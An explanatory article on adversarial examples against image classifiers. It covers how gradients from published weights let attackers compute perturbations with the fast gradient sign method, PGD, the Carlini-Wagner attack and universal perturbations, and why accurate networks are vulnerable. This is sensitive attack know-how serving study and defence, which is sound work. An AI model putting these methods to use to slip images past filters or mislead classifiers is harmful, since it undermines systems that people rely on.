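# Adversarial perturbations against image classifiers, and the risk of publishing model weights

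## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what does an attacker learn from a model's weights?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns photographs. An attacker changes a picture's pixel values so slightly that a person still sees the same object, but an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) returns the wrong category, often with high confidence. Researchers demonstrated the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and it still occurs in current models.

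An attacker can compute the change most easily with the model's weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Together with the network's design, the weights determine every answer it gives. Many developers publish these numbers, and a model whose weights anyone may download and run is called an open-weight model. Publication lets outsiders use the model, study it and look for its faults, but it also gives attackers their most useful tool. How much this matters depends on what an attacker can work out from the weights.

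### From pixels to gradients

A digital image is an array of numbers. A greyscale picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. A colour picture needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Software usually divides them by 255, so they run from 0 to 1 and one step of brightness becomes 1/255.

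A classifier is a function that takes such an array and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. The classifier's architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations) and its weights (also called parameters) together determine the function. The label for image $x$ when the weights are $\theta$ is $f(x;\theta)$.

Training sets the weights. For each labelled picture, the computer calculates a loss, a number that is small when the correct class has a high score and large when it has a low one. It then calculates the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The list of these rates is called a gradient. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, which makes it practical to train networks with millions of weights.

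An attacker can use the same gradient calculation as in training, but keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels instead. The resulting gradient is the main thing that weights give an attacker. It has one entry for each of the 150,528 numbers in the photograph, which gives the direction in which a small change to that number would raise the loss, and how steeply. If the attacker changes every number slightly in the direction that raises the loss, the effects add up.

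### The panda and its predecessors

The method came from computer security, where spammers and malware writers had long adapted to the filters used against them. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a conference in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to alter inputs so that they evaded trained classifiers. They altered a handwritten 3 until a simple classifier labelled it a 7, although it looked only faintly like one. They also added harmless keywords to malicious PDF files, and five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear detector.

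At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the same weakness in the deep networks that had recently come to dominate image recognition. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. In one set of altered photographs, every image was classified as "ostrich". Researchers had assumed that a trained network would classify an image correctly if it was very close to one the network already got right, since a change too small to see cannot turn one object into another.

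Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet labelled correctly and added a faint pattern computed from the gradient. GoogLeNet then labelled the photograph a gibbon. The two photographs look the same to a person, and the pattern resembles coloured static when magnified enough to be visible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that a standard 8-bit image file could not store the change, because it is smaller than one step of brightness. The demonstration therefore fed numbers straight into the network, and an attacker who has to upload an ordinary file needs a somewhat larger change.

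### The formal definition and the budget

Without some limit the problem is trivial, since an attacker could paint a gibbon over the panda. The limit is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon). Researchers most often measure it with the L-infinity norm, which is simply the largest change to any single number in the array. Let $y$ be the correct label of image $x$, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation. In the form that Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, give it, $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

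$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta;\theta)\neq y.$$

This describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label $t$, so the second condition becomes $f(x+\delta;\theta)=t$. An untargeted attack is enough to get a forbidden picture past a filter, but making a classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign takes a targeted attack. To find an untargeted example, an attacker with the weights searches within the budget for the $\delta$ that maximizes the loss.

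Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label first, then looked for the smallest perturbation that produced it while keeping the result a valid image. This measures the distance to the nearest adversarial example, whereas the fixed-budget version, now more common, only tests whether one exists within a set limit on the perturbation's size.

The usual budget for colour photographs is 8/255, and 4/255 is a common stricter choice. At 8/255, a colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. The experiments in Robey (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, allow 0.3 of the full range on MNIST digits and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the larger budget for digits by noting that a digit is nearly all "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read it after a big shift in grey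 level.

### What it is not

The panda's pattern looks like random noise but affects a classifier differently. On one small digit network, Szegedy and colleagues needed perturbations averaging only 0.058 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to make the network misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. When they increased the noise until people could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got 51% of them right. Random changes raise the loss at some pixels and lower it at others, so their effects cancel on average, whereas an adversarial perturbation changes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss.

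Blur, bad lighting and heavy compression also cause mistakes, but unlike adversarial perturbations, they aren't chosen to fool the model. Networks have generally coped with such corruption worse than people do, though Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, note that the gap is closing as networks and training sets grow.

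*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which happen after training and do not change the model. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data or the weights. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, which is later added to any image the attacker wants misclassified. Downloading published weights does not allow either attack on the original model, because the attacker can read the weights but cannot change the copy that other people run.

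### Degrees of access

Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) sorts evasion attacks by whether they rely on gradients, scores, final decisions, or a surrogate, which is a substitute model that the attacker controls. The table uses the same categories and adds what an attacker can compute in each case.

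| What the attacker can reach | Typical case | What the attacker can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | A downloaded open-weight model, or a stolen file | The exact gradient for any image and any target label, with unlimited private trials |
| Scores for each class | An online service that reports its confidence | An estimate of the gradient, from how scores move between similar images |
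| Final label only | A service that returns one answer | Whether a given image changes the label and, after many tries, roughly where the change happens |
| No access | A system the attacker cannot test beforehand | Nothing about the target directly; only the gradient of a surrogate, in the hope that the perturbation carries over |

An attack that uses the target model's weights is called white-box, and one that doesn't is called black-box. A black-box attacker who sees only the model's scores, and who measures the effect of each color value separately, needs about 150,000 queries to estimate one gradient for a 224 × 224 photograph. An attacker with the weights can compute that gradient in one backward pass, on a machine where the model's owner can't count or stop the attempts. Practical query attacks need far fewer queries, but they still have to estimate what an attacker with the weights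 can calculate.

An open-weight release must also include the architecture, since the weights are useless without it. It may leave out the training data, the training code and records of how the developers tuned the model. It also leaves out whatever a company adds to the model in a finished product, such as software that crops and resizes pictures, extra filters, query limits and human reviewers.

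Definitions of "white-box" vary a little. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attackers with full knowledge, including the training data, and call an attacker who has the parameters but not the data "gray-box". Jung and Szyller's white-box attacker has the architecture, parameters, loss function, gradients and any defence, and their list does not mention training data. The narrower list is the relevant one for adversarial perturbations, because an attacker can calculate the gradient from the weights, the architecture and the picture without the training data. Keeping the training data secret while publishing the weights therefore does not make the calculation any harder.

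### Can people see the change?

Papers often call these perturbations imperceptible, often without anyone having checked whether people can see them. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, a 2019 behavioural study, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than a hundred citations, measured perturbations by pixel norms such as L-infinity. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and none of the rest offered evidence that the measure matched human vision. In the study's own experiments, no pixel norm matched human vision. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, does not use the word "imperceptible", even for its smallest perturbation budget of 8/255.

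The definition also doesn't require the perturbation to be invisible. Elsayed and colleagues stress that an adversarial example only has to cause a mistake, which means that the right answer must stay the same. Perturbations within the standard budget of 8/255 can fail even this condition. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes some, made against an unusually resistant classifier, that "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well.

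Whether a perturbation misleads people is a separate question from whether they notice it. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures of, for example, cats and dogs for about 63 milliseconds each. They computed the perturbations on ten networks at once, with a large, visible budget of 32/255. People made more errors on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and more than when the same perturbation was upside down. The second comparison suggests that the pattern itself misled them, beyond any effect of reduced image quality. With unlimited time, they generally named the object correctly.

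Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations. Their participants saw two altered versions of one picture, such as an omelette, and chose the one that looked more like a target, such as a cat. At 2/255, they chose the version perturbed towards the target on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time. When people had to say what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16/255. The perturbations do influence people, but only slightly, whereas they change the network's answer outright.

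Studies disagree about how easily people notice the changes. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been altered, after seeing examples of what to look for. They caught most of the perturbed pictures at a budget of 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255, but did poorly at smaller budgets. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests attacks at budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 on models that handle both images and text, and concludes, partly from a user study, that its perturbations are hard to detect. The two studies used different pictures and attacks, so perturbations with the same epsilon may well differ greatly in visibility.

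So 8/255 is a poor guide to what people fail to notice. It is also far more than an attacker needs against an undefended classifier. A budget of 1/255, at which people were bad at telling altered pictures from clean ones, cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15% on photographs from the same bird collection as the 330-person survey.

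## How does an attacker who has the weights compute a perturbation?

In symbols, one step of training and one step of an attack differ only in what moves and in which direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x,y;\theta), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta).$$

Here $L$ is the loss for picture $x$ with correct label $y$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\nabla_\theta L$ and $\nabla_x L$ are the gradients of $L$ with respect to the weights and the pixels.

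To get a particular wrong label $t$, the attacker computes the loss against $t$ instead of $y$ and changes the image in the direction that lowers it. Ordinary training software can calculate either gradient, so an attacker with the weights needs no special tools. The main attacks differ in how the attacker chooses the steps and keeps the total change small.

### A linear example

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results:

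$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b.$$

The attack doesn't use the constant $b$. Suppose a positive score means "panda" and a negative one means "gibbon". A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ numbers. Suppose also that every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and that the attacker may change each number by at most 4/255, or about 0.0157.

Moving a single number by the full amount changes the score by 0.001 × 0.0157, which is less than two hundred-thousandths. But an attacker who knows the weights can make all the changes push the same way. To lower the score, the attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. The total shift is

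$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 2.36.$$

An attacker without the weights might toss a coin for each number and move it up or down accordingly. Roughly half the changes then raise the score, half lower it, and they nearly cancel. A sum of $n$ random steps of equal size typically ends up about $\sqrt{n}$ steps from zero, so the typical shift is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 0.006.$$

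This is smaller by a factor of 388, the square root of 150,528, although every number moved by exactly as much as before.

Classifiers of this kind usually convert the score into a probability with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If the photograph starts with a score of 1, the classifier gives "panda" a probability of 73%. The attacker who knows the weights lowers the score to −1.36 and the probability to 20%, so the label changes. A perturbation chosen by coin tosses leaves the probability at 73%.

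In this example, an attacker who has the weights can work out 150,528 plus and minus signs, but doesn't need all of them. If a share $p$ of the signs is right, the score shifts by $(2p-1)\times 2.36$. An attacker with only 60% of them right therefore moves the score by 0.47, about 78 times the typical shift from choosing the signs by coin toss. So even approximate knowledge of a model can be very useful to an attacker.

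Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general form of this argument in 2014. If a picture has $n$ values and the average size of a weight is $m$, the largest shift within a budget of $\epsilon$ per value is $\epsilon m n$. With the same budget per value, the shift grows in proportion to $n$. The advantage over random changes also grows with picture size, and is only a factor of 28 for a 784-pixel handwritten digit.

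They also tried the attack on a linear classifier they had trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary digits. When they moved every pixel by a quarter of the full range, following the signs of the weights, the error rate rose to 99%. For a linear model, this is the most damaging perturbation of that size. A person would not readily recognise a 3 or a 7 in the pattern of signs.

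### The fast gradient sign method

In a deep network, no single list of weights multiplies the pixels. The picture passes through many layers, and the effect of one pixel depends on the others. For a small enough change $\delta$, however, the loss behaves almost like a linear function, and the gradient $g=\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta)$ takes the place of the weights:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g_1\delta_1 + g_2\delta_2 + \dots + g_n\delta_n.$$

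The same reasoning then applies as before. The attacker moves every value by the whole budget, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced and used to make a classifier label the panda as a gibbon. It requires one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts its sign.

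The step ignores the size of each gradient entry because the L-infinity norm limits every value separately, so leaving one pixel alone doesn't allow a bigger change elsewhere. An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, so changing one pixel less allows bigger changes to others. The best linear step then makes larger changes where the gradient is steeper, and the formula becomes $\delta=\epsilon\,g/\|g\|_2$. *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) presents the two steps as instances of one general rule.

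Jung and Szyller use the same linear approximation to estimate how easily a picture will change label. They take the margin $m(x)$, the gap between the network's score for the correct class and its score for the strongest wrong one, and calculate

$$m(x) - \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1.$$

The last term adds up the absolute values of all the gradient entries. A result below zero predicts that the label can change within the budget. In the linear example, the absolute values add up to 150.528, and multiplying by 4/255 gives 2.36 again, so any panda image with a score under 2.36 is at risk. For a deep network, the result is only an estimate. Jung and Szyller use it to find training images that are probably close to a change of label.

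In the first tests of the method, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST digits. A simple one-layer classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits, and a deeper network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a budget of 0.1 produced an error rate of about 87%. The researchers had rescaled the photographs, so this budget isn't directly comparable with today's.

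On larger photographs, increasing the budget did little to make the fast gradient sign method more effective. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the method caused error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255.

The gradient describes the network at the original picture and may not be accurate where the step ends. Many common networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed straight lines through the space of possible images and recorded where the network passed from one piece to another. The line from the original picture to its fast gradient sign version crossed noticeably more joins than a line in a random direction, so the linear approximation breaks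 down faster in the attacker's chosen direction than in most others. The attack often succeeds anyway, since it only has to raise the loss enough to change the label, but a single step raises the loss much less than the attacker could.

### Projected gradient descent

An obvious remedy is to take a small step, recalculate the gradient at the new picture, and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues tried this with the gradient sign soon after the original method appeared. The version that became standard dates from 2017 and goes by the name of projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each step follows the rule

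$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{k} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\delta^{k},y;\theta)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, usually well below the budget, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is projection, which brings the perturbation back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For example, suppose the L-infinity budget is 4/255, each step is 1/255, and a pixel's red value starts at 120 on a scale of 0 to 255. The value must then stay between 116 and 124, so if a step would take it to 125, the projection sets it back to 124. If changes to other pixels reverse the sign of the gradient entry for that value partway through, later steps lower the value. The fast gradient sign method cannot make that correction. The attacker also keeps every value within the range that an image file can hold.

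(The name is slightly confusing, as an untargeted attack goes up the loss and not down it. "Descent" comes from optimisation, where minimising something is the usual convention.)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the perturbation with the highest loss within a fixed budget. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so the 20 steps that Jung and Szyller use take about 20 times as much computation as the fast gradient sign method. Attackers often run the search several times from random starting points within the budget and keep the best result, which multiplies the computation by the number of runs.

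Researchers now usually test defences against PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used attack of its kind, and credits Madry and colleagues with the argument that it acts as a "universal first-order adversary". A first-order attack uses only the gradients of the loss. The claim is that if PGD can't find a damaging perturbation within the budget, other gradient attacks probably can't either.

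That is an observation about how networks tend to behave, and no theorem proves it. The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, and a search that always moves uphill can stop on a low one. If PGD changes the label, the attacker has a working adversarial example, but if it fails, there may still be one that the search missed.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) attacked ViT-B/16, a transformer network for classifying photographs. They used a relative of PGD that limits the sum of all the changes to a picture (the L1 norm) instead of the largest one, and it succeeded on 63.5% of images. When they added a second limit, forbidding any single value to change by more than 4/255, success rose to 67.25%. Every perturbation that satisfies both limits also satisfies the first, so the original search must have missed some adversarial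 examples.

### The smallest change that works

PGD works within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned instead to Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest perturbation that works, and made it much more powerful. For a chosen wrong label $t$, the L2 version of their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta),$$

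where $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image and

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The logits $Z_i$ are the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. Minimising $\|\delta\|_2^2$ keeps the perturbation small. The function $f$ measures how far the target label's logit is below the highest logit among the other labels, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. With $\kappa=0$, raising the target's logit beyond that point does not reduce $f$ any further. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target's logit leads by $\kappa$, so the network gives the wrong answer more confidently, but the perturbation has to be larger.

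The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to producing the target label relative to keeping the change small. If $c$ is too low, the best solution is to leave the picture almost unchanged. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on handwritten digits, the attack rarely worked with $c$ below 0.1. Above 1 it always worked, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. Their program therefore searches for the smallest $c$ that still produces the target label.

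Most of the improvement came from the choice of $f$. Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates, and the average perturbation from the worst was about three times as large as from the best. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, which developers normally use in training and which earlier attackers had reused.

When a network classifies a picture with near certainty, the probability of the target label is almost zero, and small changes to the picture barely move it. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of a probability-based objective was about one millionth near the original picture, but about one half by the time the search reached the nearest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large by the end, when the program rushes towards the wrong label and puts too little weight on keeping the changes small. The logits change at a steadier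 rate, so one value of $c$ works for the whole search.

Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each one as $\tfrac12(\tanh w_i+1)$, which always lies in that range, and searching over $w_i$. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file then rounds each value to a whole step of brightness. This can undo the attack, because a perturbation of the smallest possible size moves the picture barely across the boundary between two labels. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner adjusted individual pixel values until the wrong label returned, and they report that this repair never failed.

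In the L-infinity version, the norm depends only on the largest change, so a program minimising it directly would reduce one pixel's change until another's was the largest, then go back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth each time the attack succeeds with every change below it.

This method takes far more computation than a single gradient. When comparing the candidates for $f$, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ for each picture and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value, or 200,000 gradients in all. Their attacks typically ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but none took longer than a few minutes per picture on 2016 hardware. That delay would be unlikely to deter an attacker who has a particular picture in mind.

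The extra effort matters most when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner compared three L-infinity attacks on Inception v3, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, using 1,000 photographs it had labelled correctly. They let each attack use whatever budget it needed. The table gives each attack's success rate, followed by the average size of its successful perturbations on a scale from 0 to 1, where one step of brightness is about 0.004.

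| Attack | Any wrong label | A random wrong label | The least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100%, at 0.004 | 2%, at 0.064 | 0% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100%, at 0.004 | 99%, at 0.01 | 98%, at 0.03 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100%, at 0.004 | 100%, at 0.006 | 100%, at 0.01 |

A single step of the gradient sign attack, which uses one gradient, was enough to make the network misclassify an image, but it almost never produced a randomly chosen label, whatever the step size. The iterative version of that attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is also iterative, nearly always did. To reach the least likely label, the iterative gradient sign attack needed a perturbation about three times as large as Carlini and Wagner's.

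Carlini and Wagner's attack also showed that a gradient can disappear without making a network any safer. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. As a side effect of its training method, it made the logits roughly a hundred times larger. This pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient of the loss to zero, and the earlier attacks could not use it to find a perturbation. Carlini and Wagner took gradients from the logits instead and succeeded on every picture. An attacker who has the weights doesn't have to use the developers' loss, and can use any quantity inside the network whose gradient helps to find a perturbation.

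A more sophisticated attack doesn't always work better. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that rates how clearly a small object shows up in a CT scan. The fast gradient sign method changed the rating in up to 75% of cases, while the more sophisticated Carlini and Wagner attack changed it in only about 50%. The network returns a single number, which the researchers divided into four classes, so it had no true logits and they had to construct substitutes. This may well have weakened the Carlini and Wagner attack, which relies on logits.

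### Results on recent networks

Newer classifiers without a special defence have mostly done no better than the largely obsolete ones of 2014 and 2016. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) tested all three attacks on networks trained on condensed datasets, with at most 50 images per class. One of these networks classified 69.81% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.86% under the fast gradient sign method, 0.06% under PGD and 0.08% under the Carlini and Wagner attack. Networks trained on so few images are weaker than usual, so the comparison between the attacks is more informative than the absolute numbers.

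An attack's effect is easier to see on a better-trained network. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) includes an undefended ResNet-152 that recognises faces with 95.8% accuracy. When attacked using a version of PGD with a budget of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255), the network classified none of 1,024 test pictures correctly. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a much smaller network, fell from 95.0% to zero in the same test.

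Shirian and colleagues tested standard ImageNet classifiers under a much tighter limit. The changes to all the values in a picture could add up to no more than 20, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows a total of about 2,361 for a 224 × 224 photograph, over a hundred times as much. Three attacks still succeeded on 86% to 90% of images against ResNet-50, and on 64% to 76% against ViT-B/16.

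Some undefended systems resist attack better. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested attacks on detectors of AI-generated images that rely on a ready-made vision encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers for later parts to use. When the encoder was DINOv2, a widely used open model, PGD with full access to the weights succeeded at most 62% of the time. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026), a DenseNet classifier's lowest accuracy under attack ranged from 4.79% to 33.24%, depending on the images and the attack.

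These figures show only what particular searches found, so the networks may be more vulnerable than the figures indicate, but not less. For instance, the 62% could rise with more steps, a different objective or a larger budget. A competent PGD attack at 8/255 can reasonably be expected to reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy to nearly zero.

### One pattern for many images

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single pattern can change a network's answer on most of the pictures to which an attacker adds it. They look for a perturbation $v$ that satisfies two conditions:

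$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x}\big[\,f(x+v;\theta)\neq f(x;\theta)\,\big] \ge 1-\rho.$$

Here $\xi$ is the budget, and $\rho$ is the share of images on which the attacker can tolerate failure. The probability is taken over natural images in general, including ones the attacker has never seen.

The algorithm starts with the pattern $v=0$ and goes through sample pictures one at a time. If the current pattern already changes the network's label for a picture, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra push that would move the picture, with the pattern already added, into another class. This step uses DeepFool, which treats the network as linear near the current point, works out the shortest route to another class, moves that way and repeats. The algorithm adds the extra push to $v$ and trims the result back to the budget, as PGD does. It keeps going through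 the pictures until the pattern changes the label for a large enough share of them.

Patterns computed from 10,000 sample pictures, with a budget of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, changed the label on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Even for ResNet-152, the deepest of the six, the rate was 84.0%. These "fooling rates" count every change of label, including from one wrong label to another, so they aren't quite the same as error rates.

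A pattern computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 pictures, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, worked on more than 30% of new photographs. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) cites a later technique that needs just 64. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the order of the sample pictures, they got different patterns that worked on the same network and overlapped very little, so learning to recognise and block one pattern would not be enough to protect it.

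Universal perturbations have several drawbacks for an attacker. The budget of 10/255 is larger than most undefended networks require for a perturbation tailored to one image. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) says that people can often just barely see a distortion of that size, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their patterns only "quasi-imperceptible". The search is also slow, and *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) describes the computation as "quite expensive".

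The original method doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong label the classifier gives either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their patterns pushed most pictures towards a few dominant labels, and they suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. The attacker also can't choose which kinds of object to affect, and a system that suddenly mislabels nearly everything is likely to attract attention. *CD-UAP* (2020) addresses this with patterns designed to make the classifier mislabel only selected classes.

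A universal pattern lets an attacker do most of the work in advance. Computing the pattern requires the weights, a set of sample pictures and a long search. After that, anyone can apply it to a new picture with one addition per pixel value, which is fast enough for live video, without having the weights or understanding how the pattern was found.

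## Why do accurate classifiers have these weaknesses?

A network can label 95% of new photographs correctly and still mislabel nearly all of them after an attacker changes each pixel's brightness by a few steps. Researchers have disagreed about the reason since 2013. The answer affects how risky it is to publish a model's weights. If the weakness lies in one network's particular weights, publishing them exposes mainly that network. If it comes from the photographs and labels that many developers use for training, a perturbation computed on a published network may also work on private ones.

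### Many small effects that add up

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples generally arise because deep networks are too simple. In their view, designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, but this near-linearity lets many tiny changes to an image add up. Researchers had previously suspected that the networks fail because they are so complicated.

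"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes these weaknesses to networks behaving almost linearly. Its best evidence is that the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear, usually fooled classifiers of handwritten digits in a single step. The argument also gives a reason to expect different networks to share weaknesses. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, their gradients have many signs in common, and an attack can succeed without getting every sign right.

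But if a network were linear around a picture, a single-step attack would be the best possible one within the allowed perturbation size. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that iterative attacks do much better, so the network's curvature must matter too. They also cite Tanay and Griffin (2016), who argued that linearity is not a sufficient explanation and attributed adversarial examples to class boundaries that tilt until they pass close to the pictures, in directions in which real pictures hardly vary.

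The linear argument explains how tiny changes can have a large effect, but it also fails to explain why training produces weights that respond so strongly to barely visible patterns. A large number of pixels helps the evidence in the original image add up too. In the linear example with 150,528 weights, if the values in a panda photograph agreed with the weights as well as the attacker's changes do, the photograph would score tens of points, and a shift of 2.36 would not matter.

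### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks respond to such patterns because the patterns help them find the right label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a faint texture that often occurs in photographs of frogs is as useful as a frog's outline, even if no person would notice it.

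They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has done their worst within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \;\;\text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 \;\;\text{(robust)}.$$

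$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures. A useful feature that fails the second test is called "non-robust", and an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

To show that ordinary photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, whose pictures fall into ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. For each training picture they picked a new label, then perturbed the picture so that the network would return that label. The perturbation had an L2 length of at most 0.5, equivalent to just over two steps of brightness for every colour value.
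3. They discarded the correct label and kept the new one, so a picture of a cat might now carry the label "deer".
4. They trained a second network from scratch on nothing but these altered pictures and their new labels.
5. They tested the second network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The second training set looks almost entirely mislabelled to a person. In one version, the researchers chose the new labels at random, so a network that learned only from what people can see should have scored no better than guessing (10%). In the other, they used a fixed rule that relabelled every cat as, say, a deer. A network that learned only from visible features would then call a normal cat a deer and score close to zero. The table gives the actual accuracy on ordinary photographs, including those from a reduced version of ImageNet.

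| Pictures used for training | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, they got 62.0% and 33.4%.

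Under the fixed rule, only the perturbation could connect a picture of a cat with real deer. The second network learned from the perturbation, which helped it recognise deer it had never seen. The perturbation must therefore have contained real evidence for "deer" that people do not notice.

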